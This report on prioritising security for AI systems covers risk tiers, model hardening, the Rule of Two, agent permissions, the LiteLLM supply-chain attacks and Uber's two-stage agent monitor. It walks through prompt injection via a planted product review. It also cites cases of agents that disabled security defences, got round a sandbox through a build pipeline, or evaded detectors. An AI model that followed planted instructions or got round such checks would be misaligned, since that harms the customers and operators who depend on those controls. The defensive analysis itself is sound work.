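| Top | Caps on payments, human approval of unusual actions, a tested off switch, a thorough attack test after every change |
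| Middle | A separate login with minimal access, an automated attack test after every change |
| Bottom | An inventory entry, routine software updates, a new score whenever the data, tools or users change |

Human approval only works if the reviewer has time to think. An employee who reviews 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC warns about high-volume approvals in its framework for this reason, and that a reviewer may also need the expertise and authority to stop an action.

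If the description tool shared a login with the refund agent, its scores for harm and access would both rise to 3. Its total would be 8, which would put it in the top tier until the shop gave it a separate login.

Adding up points is crude, and CERT/CC criticizes CVSS for the same flaw of doing arithmetic on rankings. If a system's failure would ruin the company, but no outsider can reach it and it has little access, it would score 5, the same as the sales forecasts. The shop can fix this by putting any system capable of ruinous or irreversible harm in the top tier, regardless of its total.

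A team that scores exposure only by outsiders' access can also underestimate the risk from agents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents doing harmless tasks exploited weaknesses or disabled security defences when they met obstacles, without any malicious instruction. An agent with wide permissions may therefore need strong controls even if it never reads text from outsiders.

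The team also has to check that it has enough staff to follow its own rules. Suppose a top-tier system takes 200 hours of specialist work a year, a middle-tier one 40 and a bottom-tier one 4. With 15 systems at the top, 45 in the middle and 140 at the bottom, the work comes to 5,360 hours a year, or between three and four employees. If managers get 15 systems promoted from the middle to the top, it rises to 7,760 hours, or almost five employees. If the team didn't hire anyone, the refund agent would get less attention because less important systems had joined its tier.

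### When a model doesn't need hardening

Once a security team decides that a system deserves strong protection, the team can harden the model, for example by training it to withstand altered inputs, or change what surrounds the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real-world applications may not immediately need a hardened model, because attacks are unlikely or a control outside machine learning works better.

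An earlier version of the paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), includes a simple cost model. Suppose a model gets a fraction *A* of ordinary inputs right, and a fraction *p* of all its inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Hardening lowers accuracy by *z*, but the hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

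*z* = *pA*.

For a model that is right 95% of the time, with attacks making up 1% of inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points. Hardening is worth considering only if it lowers accuracy by no more than that, to 94.05%. Below 94.05%, the hardened model's extra mistakes on honest customers outnumber the attacks it stops.

Hardening also costs money, partly because the training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If the extra cost is *D* per decision, hardening pays only when *z* is below *pA* and an error costs more than

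*D* / (*pA* − *z*).

Suppose the shop's fraud model makes a million decisions a year and hardening it would cost £50,000 a year, or 5p per decision. With the same accuracy and attack rate as before, hardening that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point is worth the money only if an error costs more than about £11. If it lowers accuracy by a full point, it isn't worth the money however much an error costs.

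The assumption that all errors cost the same matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an honest mistake, for instance because a fraudster moves a loan abroad where nobody can recover it. If an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, before training costs, is

*z* = *pkA* / (1 − *p* + *pk*).

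When *k* is 10, the limit in the example rises from 0.95 points to almost 9, so a hardened model could make many more ordinary mistakes and still be the better choice. The attack rate isn't fixed because, as Goodfellow pointed out, an attacker can repeat an input that works. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to set an upper bound on *p*. If the shop checks 1,000 decisions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, provided its staff can recognise an attack.

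Raff and colleagues also rate the likelihood of different attacks. They consider altered inputs a realistic threat even when the attacker knows little about the model. They think defenders can largely prevent the theft of training data with differential privacy, and that few people would bother to steal a model they could build themselves. They call poisoning unrealistic, and they dismiss attacks that require complete knowledge of the model as impractical, since someone with that much access to a company usually has easier ways to harm it.

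These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the one on poisoning seems to be stated too confidently. Raff and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic signature to each labelled example so that any later change can be detected. This protects data after the firm has collected it, but an attacker may already have poisoned it at the source, as could happen with the shop's old support chats.

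Their case for controls outside the model is stronger. A Chinese government office used facial recognition to approve invoices, and thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to defraud it of $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would have made a fake face much less useful even if the model remained as easy to fool. The shop could likewise require customers to return expensive items before it pays a refund, so that a faked photograph of a broken kettle would no longer be enough.

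Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for successful companies whose models other firms build into their products. One of their examples is Cylance, an antivirus program that used a model to recognise malicious files. Anyone could install it at home and study it, and researchers found text that made it accept malicious files. Hardening the model was one of the few defences available. Raff and colleagues also expect the model to eventually become the easiest target as companies close other routes, so they recommend that every company include hardening in its long-term plans.

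### How real attackers get past models

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how attackers deceive models in practice. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer, and many academic attacks use it to find the most effective change. The researchers obtained logs from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the most frequently copied sites. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

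The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20, and left out the company's name altogether in 16. Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, although the researchers admit that they can't prove how an attacker made a page. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it leaves out any that fooled the detector completely. The most sophisticated attacks would probably be among those.

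The study is a reason to worry less about elaborate attacks, but simple tricks can still work. It also supports using controls outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook uses four layers to stop spam. The first checks whether a program is posting automatically, the second whether the account is genuine, and the third whether it behaves like a spammer's. Only the last examines the content. A spammer has to pass all four and usually can't tell which one stopped him.

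Both papers rest on cases from before companies began connecting agents to payment systems and email. Some attacks in 2026 still fit the pattern. Attackers targeted Langflow and LiteLLM through ordinary software flaws, such as SQL injection, and hardening a model would not have stopped them.

AI agents now take part in attacks. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to the Khaleej Times article *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the number involved at about 700. These cases undermine estimates of *p* that assume skilled attackers are scarce or always want money, but they don't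 show that attackers have begun to exploit the weaknesses models learn.

Prompt injection needs only ordinary text, which fits the finding that attackers prefer simple methods. The claim that attacks are unlikely therefore doesn't apply to an agent that reads messages from the public. The advice to look outside the model first still holds, because hardened models stopped almost no adaptive attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A cap on refunds is thus safer than a hardened model alone.

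Nobody has a good count of attacks on models in use. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. Attacks may be rare, but they may also go unreported, because a company that does not monitor its models would not notice them.

### How AI developers protect model weights

Model weights are an obvious top-tier asset for a company that trains the most advanced models. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Gekker and colleagues describe the weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and a priority target for foreign intelligence services.

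The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make untargeted or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their routine operations |
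| 5 | The most capable of those organisations in their highest-priority operations |

A developer using RAND's levels starts by choosing the attacker it wants to stop, whereas the shop starts by scoring the system and then chooses controls. The developer also has to admit which attackers it does not expect to stop. Anthropic did so in the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which later versions have replaced. Its "ASL-3" security standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies, employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It excluded both states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

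Anthropic excluded those attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not make them much more dangerous. This is a judgement about harm rather than the likelihood of an attack, and they may well be the attackers who most want the weights. But a standard that names the attackers it excludes is more useful than a general promise of strong security, because outsiders can see what risk remains. The shop can do the same on a smaller scale. For instance, it might record that its refund agent should withstand ordinary fraudsters but need not withstand a foreign intelligence service.

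### How experts ranked security projects

The field as a whole also has limited resources. The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, ranks projects that would improve AI security in general, not the systems of one company. It still shows how much a ranking depends on the question asked.

The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted how many existing efforts had the same aim. They then calculated

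cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The two rankings differ sharply. This is a selection from both:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Frameworks for controlling agents' permissions | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects weights and data while in use | 42.7 | 0.02 |
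| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The collection of guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness because it is easy, although the experts scored its importance low. Confidential computing ranks near the bottom because it takes a lot of work and many groups are already working on it. Dividing the table's importance scores by its cost-effectiveness scores gives the combined weight of effort and existing work, which is about 4 for the guidance and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. A team that always picked the most cost-effective job would spend years writing guidance before restricting what its agents may do.

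Small differences in importance scores mean little. The researchers converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so if one of 14 experts changes a rating from 4 to 5, the average rises by more than 6 points. The five most important projects scored between 41.0 and 46.9, so one changed rating could reorder them. The count of existing efforts is also uncertain, because the researchers could find few projects that companies or governments keep secret.

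Some of the researchers disclose that they could profit from their own recommendations. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The company sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the proposals on agents. Independent reviewers without a financial stake checked the paper for bias. The experts' votes decided the ranking, but auditing and red teaming, which Irregular sells, came second and third for cost-effectiveness, so that result needs support from people who don't sell these services.

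### Switching a system off

Some systems are not worth running, even when a defence for them would be worth its price. Suppose a defence costing £20,000 a year cuts a shop's expected yearly loss from £50,000 to £20,000. If the shop keeps the system, it should buy the defence, because the total yearly cost falls from £50,000 to £40,000. But if the system earns only £30,000 a year, the shop loses money with or without the defence and should switch the system off.

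A company can also withdraw a system partially or temporarily. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, that did not meet strengthened security requirements, according to Reuters. Withdrawing systems this way makes a tier's controls a condition for running them, which prevents the common outcome where a system stays in use for years without its required protections.

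The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, in effect giving up some product development. Few other companies could spare so many engineers. Neither decision shows by itself how much safer the company's systems became.

Withdrawing a system can cause problems besides lost income. If the shop bans a useful assistant, employees may replace it with free public tools that the shop doesn't know about, known as shadow AI. Staff must also be able to do the work without the system. If nobody remembers how to process refunds by hand, managers will hesitate to switch the agent off during an attack. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to prepare for a system that keeps running but does the wrong thing, as well as for one that stops. When the shop withdraws an agent, it must also revoke the agent's logins, or an attacker may still be able to use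 them.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Systems in the lower tiers keep more of their risk. The manager whose department uses the system and bears the loss should decide whether to accept that risk, and needs the authority to pay for more protection or switch the system off. The security team should explain what could go wrong but leave the decision to the manager, because the team neither benefits from the system nor decides whether to keep it. For the product description tool, the head of marketing could sign a short record of the remaining risk, the reason for accepting it and the date of the next review.

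According to Greenberg Traurig, under the OCC's framework a bank is accountable for its use of AI even when another company develops or hosts it. This applies even if a supplier has built its product on a third company's model without the bank's knowledge.

A manager's acceptance of a risk should also expire. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single check may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates or new prompts. Accepting the risk of a tool that writes drafts does not cover the risk of one that publishes them. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before it has finished checking it, but should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The shop could allow a similar exception for a few weeks, with a fixed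 end date.

Managers who each see only their own system can't judge the total risk. Suppose each of the shop's 140 bottom-tier systems has a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs £50,000. Each manager sees an expected loss of £500 a year and reasonably accepts it. Together, the systems have an expected loss of £70,000 a year, and if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 76%. If all 140 share a weakness that lets one attack hit them all, the shop instead has a 1% chance a year of losing £7 million. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the risk of their models both individually and together. The chief executive or the board should decide whether to accept the risk of a loss that large, since no head of department could cover it.

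Some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. If a thief copies customers' addresses from a bottom-tier system, the customers suffer even when the shop has budgeted for the loss. The shop still has legal duties to them after a manager signs off on the risk, so the harm score has to include their losses as well as the shop's.

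## Controls that cover many systems at once

If many systems have to pass the same point to reach a model, a tool or a software package, a security team can build and maintain one control there for all of them. Sorting systems into tiers, by contrast, assumes that the team protects each system separately.

Suppose it takes 60 hours in the first year to restrict one system's access separately, while a shared control takes 2,000 hours to build and another 5 to connect each system. For *n* systems, the shared control takes less work if

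2,000 + 5*n* < 60*n*,

which is true from 37 systems upwards. For the online shop's 200 systems, it takes 3,000 hours instead of 12,000.

Many shared controls also transfer between systems better than filters that try to recognise prompt injection. A login without permission to pay refunds cannot pay them, whichever model uses it and whatever that model has read. OpenAI advises companies to choose authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing goals its owner did not intend).

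### The main shared controls

A gateway is a server that passes requests to models and tools. LiteLLM, the proxy whose SQL injection flaw entered KEV in May 2026, is a popular one. LiteLLM (2026) describes a version that handles traffic to models, MCP servers and other agents, and applies the permissions and spending limit of whoever made the request. With a gateway, the shop can block an unapproved model everywhere at once and keep its suppliers' access keys in one place instead of 200. The gateway doesn't affect traffic that bypasses it, and it can't detect whether a customer or an attacker prompted a permitted refund.

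If each agent has its own identity, the team can see which agent did what and revoke one agent's access without disturbing the others. Goel also recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, temporary credentials that never give an agent more rights than the person it is working for. These tokens need extra infrastructure, and an attacker who takes over that person's account still gets all of the person's rights.

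Agents can also pass work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only shrink along the way. If *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ are the permissions of the person and of each agent in the chain, the last agent may use only

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

the permissions that all of them have. Suppose an employee who may read orders and pay refunds asks one agent with the same permissions for help, and it calls a second agent that may read orders and send email. The second agent can then only read orders. Tallam's test program applied this rule correctly in every trial and took only millionths of a second per decision, but Tallam has not yet tested the whole design on working agents.

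Least privilege has more direct evidence behind it. Goel repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 after adding one countermeasure to each scenario, again with ten runs each:

| What the agent did wrong | Countermeasure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a command line for a task that needed only files | Allow only the necessary tools | 40% | 0% |
| Followed instructions planted in a file | Filter the file's content | 90% | 50% |
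| Read secrets from its surroundings | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Ran scripts that sent secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

The three countermeasures that limited what the agent could use or run worked every time, while the filter still let half the attacks through. The filter added nearly 54 minutes to the measured running time because the agent kept retrying. The shorter list of tools reduced task completion from 70% to 60%, and the other measures left it at 100%. Ten runs is a small sample, and a countermeasure that fails 26% of the time would still work in all ten about one time in twenty. Goel also fitted each countermeasure to a known problem, which a company can't always do.

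A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an agent's commands away from other machines and passwords. It limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. Goel warns that a coding agent inside a sandbox may still be able to start the company's build pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox, often with more powerful credentials, so the agent can use it to do things the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

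A company can also require developers to install models and code from an internal store of approved versions. Python programmers normally get code from PyPI, a public index that gains 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware there arrives in new packages, some of which imitate well-known names. An approved store keeps these out, but it doesn't help when attackers tamper with a genuine package the team already trusts.

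Finally, the shop can require human approval for irreversible actions. If 5% of its 400 daily refunds exceed £100, a reviewer who checks only those has 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, compared with 72 seconds if they checked every refund. An attacker could respond by requesting many £99 refunds, so the shop also needs to limit the daily total.

### One attack on two agents

Suppose someone hides instructions in a kettle review to look up the last 500 orders, email them to a given address, and refund an order to a given card. When a logged-in customer later asks whether the kettle is suitable for hard water, the refund agent retrieves the review, and the model follows the instructions.

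In one version of the system, the agent has broad access through company-wide accounts, while in the other it has a token valid only for the current chat and customer.

| What the model requests | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| The last 500 orders | The database returns them | The database returns only this customer's orders |
| An email to the attacker | The email tool sends it | The tool can write only to the customer's own address |
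| A refund to the attacker's card | The payment provider pays it | The provider refunds only the card that paid, up to the price of the order |

In both versions, the attacker controls the model undetected. With broad access, the shop loses 500 customers' data and some money. With narrow access, the customer gets a copy of their own orders and perhaps an undeserved £40 refund. The attacker gains nothing, though that might still satisfy someone who only wants to harm the shop. If 300 customers a day triggered the instruction, the refunds would cost £12,000 a day, but the daily limit helps here too.

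Limiting the agent's access doesn't control what it tells the customer. The review could still make the agent recommend a dangerous use of the kettle or include a link to a fake payment page.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide which access to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

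- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. A new session starts with an empty context, so text planted in the previous session is gone.

The rule builds on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get text to the agent, make it read something private and have it send that out, so blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that agents already in use at companies often have all three parts of the trifecta.

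Meta uses an imaginary email assistant to show how each restriction reduces usefulness. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so it can't summarise an enquiry from a new customer. Without B, it can't access the real inbox, so there is little it can do. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks each draft. The last version is the most practical for many users, but checking drafts takes up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

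Other agents can give up a different property. A research agent can browse the web freely in a sandbox that contains no private data. A coding agent can change internal systems if a filter limits it to text by trusted authors, although someone then has to review the harmless material that the filter blocks. Meta also allows an agent to switch during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

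The shop's refund agent has all three properties. Cutting off its access to reviews would not be enough to let it keep its access to orders and payments, because the customer's messages are also untrustworthy. Under the rule, a person or a reliable program would therefore need to check each refund. A program can confirm that the money goes back to the original card, but not that the kettle is broken.

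A security team can apply the rule to all its systems by recording three yes-or-no answers for each one. These answers do not measure how much harm a system could do. For example, an agent that can pay £5 and one that can pay £5 million both have property C. Removing property A also does not protect a system if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent agents from making mistakes or false statements, that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that least privilege is still necessary. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no test of how many attacks the rule stops.

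### Setting permissions automatically

An agent that helps engineers may need the code repository for one task and the company's internal wiki for another. If it always has both, it has more access than either task needs, but employees can't write a new list of permissions for every request.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes choosing an agent's permissions automatically. First, the agent's department sets the maximum. A separate model then reads the user's request and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules break up dangerous combinations. In the paper's imaginary company, an agent that can read the database can't also send external email or make web requests. An engineering agent asked to summarise a wiki page would get permission only to read the wiki, although its department allows twelve other tools.

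An attacker who can change the wording of the request may fool the model that predicts permissions. Even then, the agent can't get more permissions than the department's maximum, and the fixed rules still apply. The design works less well when a task turns out to require something the original request didn't mention. For example, an agent that reads a fault report may discover that it also needs to inspect the code.

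Noyan has not yet tested this system. So far, a language model has written 600 synthetic requests for the imaginary company and listed the permissions each one needs. One human expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and agreed closely with the model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.967 after the expert reconsidered the disagreements. Even then, only 85% of the requests had exactly the right set of permissions, and the rest would have had at least one too many or too few.

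The paper also reports a 93% drop in requests that needed more than their department allowed, from 46 to 3. Much of the drop came from raising the departments' limits, for example by letting three more departments read email, so it doesn't mean that agents became safer. The synthetic requests were useful for finding gaps in the company's policy, but real employees may ask for things that a language model wouldn't generate.

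Google's BeyondCorp model, introduced in 2014, checks a person's identity and device before letting them into an application. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), also from Google, proposes checking each action that a person or agent takes on each piece of data instead. Fixed rules set a minimum level of security, and an AI system adds stricter checks when something looks unusual. To decide quickly, it prepares information in advance about what each employee is working on, how sensitive each document is and who normally uses it.

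In one example, a salesperson who handles financial firms in the north-eastern United States uses an agent called SalesGenie, which tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this because the person, the agent and the device are all legitimate. Beyond Zero would detect that the document has nothing to do with the salesperson's work. It would prompt the salesperson to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. If the salesperson failed to do so and their other activity looked suspicious, it would cut off some or all of their access.

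Valente and Zalewski describe a direction Google is moving in and report no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the system would stop or how often it would interrupt honest work. If employees and agents performed a million actions a day and the system wrongly challenged 0.1% of them, that would be 1,000 unnecessary challenges a day. The system also depends on extensive monitoring of employees. In another example, an administrator arouses suspicion by looking up answers to basic questions about a system, which an honest newcomer might also do. A hijacked agent might not look unusual if it stays within its normal work, for example by paying a false refund to a real customer.

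### When attackers compromise a shared component

The main objection to shared controls is that one failure can affect every system behind them. For example, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

In the first case, a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for flaws, and then moved through several other developer tools, according to Datadog Security Labs. LiteLLM used Trivy in its release process, so the compromise exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts the first malicious upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with a second version soon after.

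Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the malware stole cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys. The first version ran when a program loaded certain parts of LiteLLM. The second ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions tried to spread to other machines and to leave the attackers a way back in.

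PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM reports an exposure of only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it runs the index and published a detailed timeline. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The discovery was partly luck, since a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself and crash a machine, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*.

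Download counts overstate the number of victims, and stolen data gives a better indication of the attack's reach. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. These links don't show that attackers broke into all of those companies.

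LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by moving releases to a private code repository, signing its packages and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October, the company's own pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version. The signature proved where the package came from, but not that it was safe. PyPI offered the package for 1 hour 44 minutes, and some ready-to-run Docker images of LiteLLM contained the malware for about two and a half hours.

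According to early accounts, the attacker found three engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. LiteLLM later said that parts of its first-day account were inaccurate or incomplete, so the details of how the attacker got access are less certain than the malicious release itself.

Trend Micro notes that gateways are valuable to attackers because of the keys and cloud credentials they hold. These can also leak without an attack. In March, LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails, which check requests for unwanted content, had caused its software to log users' credentials where other staff could read them.

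A team can estimate how reliable a gateway has to be. Suppose each of the shop's 200 systems has a 5% chance a year of an attack that costs £50,000, and a gateway cuts that chance to 2%. The gateway saves an average of £300,000 a year. If a break-in at the gateway caused the same loss at all 200 systems, it would cost £10 million. Ignoring running costs, the gateway is worth having only if the yearly chance of such a break-in is below 3%. A shop that couldn't survive a £10 million loss should demand a much lower figure.

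However, avoiding a gateway might not remove the danger. If 80 teams each installed LiteLLM in their own systems, one bad release could reach all 80, and the security team would have 80 places to clean up.

### Redundancy, delayed updates and separation

A backup gateway keeps systems running when the main one breaks down. Without a backup, a shop that follows Tallam's recommendation to refuse any action the controls can't check will lose every system behind the gateway for almost nine hours a year, even if the gateway works 99.9% of the time. A backup doesn't stop an attacker from stealing keys. If it holds the same keys as the main gateway, the attacker has a second place to steal them from, and if it runs the same software, one malicious update can compromise both. Using a different product for the backup avoids the risk of a shared update, but the team then has to learn and maintain two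 products.

Delaying updates would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases, which disappeared within three hours. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. It also recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each package and a checksum that reveals any change to it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the latest version. By contrast, METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) quotes the company behind LiteLLM as saying that users of its official Docker image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions.

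Waiting also delays security fixes. Attackers were exploiting Langflow within 20 hours of disclosure, so a three-day delay would have left its users exposed. PyPI therefore advises teams to let urgent security updates through, which requires someone to identify them. The delay helps only if other people find the malware in that time. In October, security companies spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but a quieter attack could go undetected for longer than the delay.

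LiteLLM plans to give organisations fixes for its worst flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Anyone who relies on the public version will get those fixes later.

Separation limits how much an attacker gets from one break-in. The shop could put its 15 top-tier systems behind their own gateway, with their own keys, and leave the other 185 on the shared one. It could also have the payment provider enforce the refund limits, so an attacker who stole the gateway's key still couldn't exceed them. Each extra gateway needs its own updates, tests and staff time, which reduces the savings from sharing one.

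Software teams can also divide the power to release software among several people. In Help Net Security's account of the October attack, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete records. The second approval didn't help because the attacker had stolen both people's tokens from the same logs. Separate approvals protect a release only if an attacker has to break into separate places to fake them. They also slow down repairs. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM had temporarily widened its release rights that week so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day.

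## Monitoring and testing only part of what runs

Shared controls limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't reveal the hijacking. Someone has to examine what the agent read and did to detect it, and no team can study every conversation closely. Security teams therefore monitor some activity more thoroughly than the rest and run test attacks on only some of their systems.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

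In two-stage monitoring, a quick check screens every session and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough check. If the first check costs *c*₁ per session, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of sessions, the average cost per session is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, and a quick check costs 1p per conversation while a thorough one costs 10p. Checking every conversation thoroughly would cost £1,000 a day. If the quick check runs on every conversation and sends 5% of them for a thorough check, both checks together cost £150 a day.

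The saving comes with more missed attacks, because an attack raises an alert only if both stages flag it. If the quick check flags 90% of attacks and the thorough one flags 80% of those, the shop finds 72% of attacks instead of 80%. False alarms also become rarer, because both stages must flag a harmless conversation before it raises an alert.

### Uber's detector for AI agents

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Uber has run for more than ten months. The system covers over 7,200 of the company's computers and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

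Ordinary security software can record that an agent opened a file or contacted a website, but not why. Uber's program also collects the user's request, the model's intermediate reasoning, the tool calls and their results. If an employee asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent then reads login keys and contacts an outside server, the mismatch is visible in the record. The program runs once an hour, takes about 0.2 seconds, and reads the logs that three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) keep on each laptop. A home-made agent keeps no such log, so the company still has to find unknown agents another way.

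In the first stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each session and closes only the clearly harmless ones. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest. It can look up a catalogue of known attacks, the company's security rules and the source code of the tools the agent used.

The researchers tested the system on 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks, and compared it with three other detectors:

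| Detector | Attacks found (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's system | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

At 10,000 sessions a day, LlamaFirewall would raise about 1,500 false alarms. No company could investigate that many every day, so a detector with that false alarm rate would be useless even if it found every attack.

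The comparison probably makes Uber's system look better than it is, because its developers also wrote the test and organised the system's catalogue of attacks around the same 17 techniques that the test covers. On AgentDojo, a test created by other researchers, Uber's system found all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks, while LlamaFirewall found 37 attacks and raised 21 false alarms. Both tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues have used adaptive attacks to beat other detectors that did well on such tests.

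The results also varied by type of attack. The system found all nine attacks that tried to get around security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. An agent misusing its legitimate access may look much like one doing its job. Removing unnecessary access is a better defense against those attacks than monitoring for them.

### What the first stage saves and what it misses

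The first stage closed 40.7% of the test tasks without further investigation. When the researchers removed it and sent every task to the second stage, detection rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, so the first stage had apparently closed about five attacks as harmless. Removing it also raised the cost by 29%, increased the average time to check a task from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds, and produced two false alarms. The new detection rate matches 33 of 41 attacks, so one of the 42 seems to have dropped out of that run.

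Whether that is a good trade depends more on the work of investigating false alarms than on the cost of computing. At the test's prices, sending all 10,000 daily sessions to the second stage would add only about $70 a day, although real sessions may be longer than the test tasks. A rate of two false alarms in 260 tasks would give staff about 77 to investigate each day.

However, the test was too small to show that the two-stage version avoids this problem. It produced no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, or about 115 false alarms a day. A team can adjust the balance by changing how readily the first stage passes sessions on. For the refund agent, the shop might skip the first stage and accept the extra alerts.

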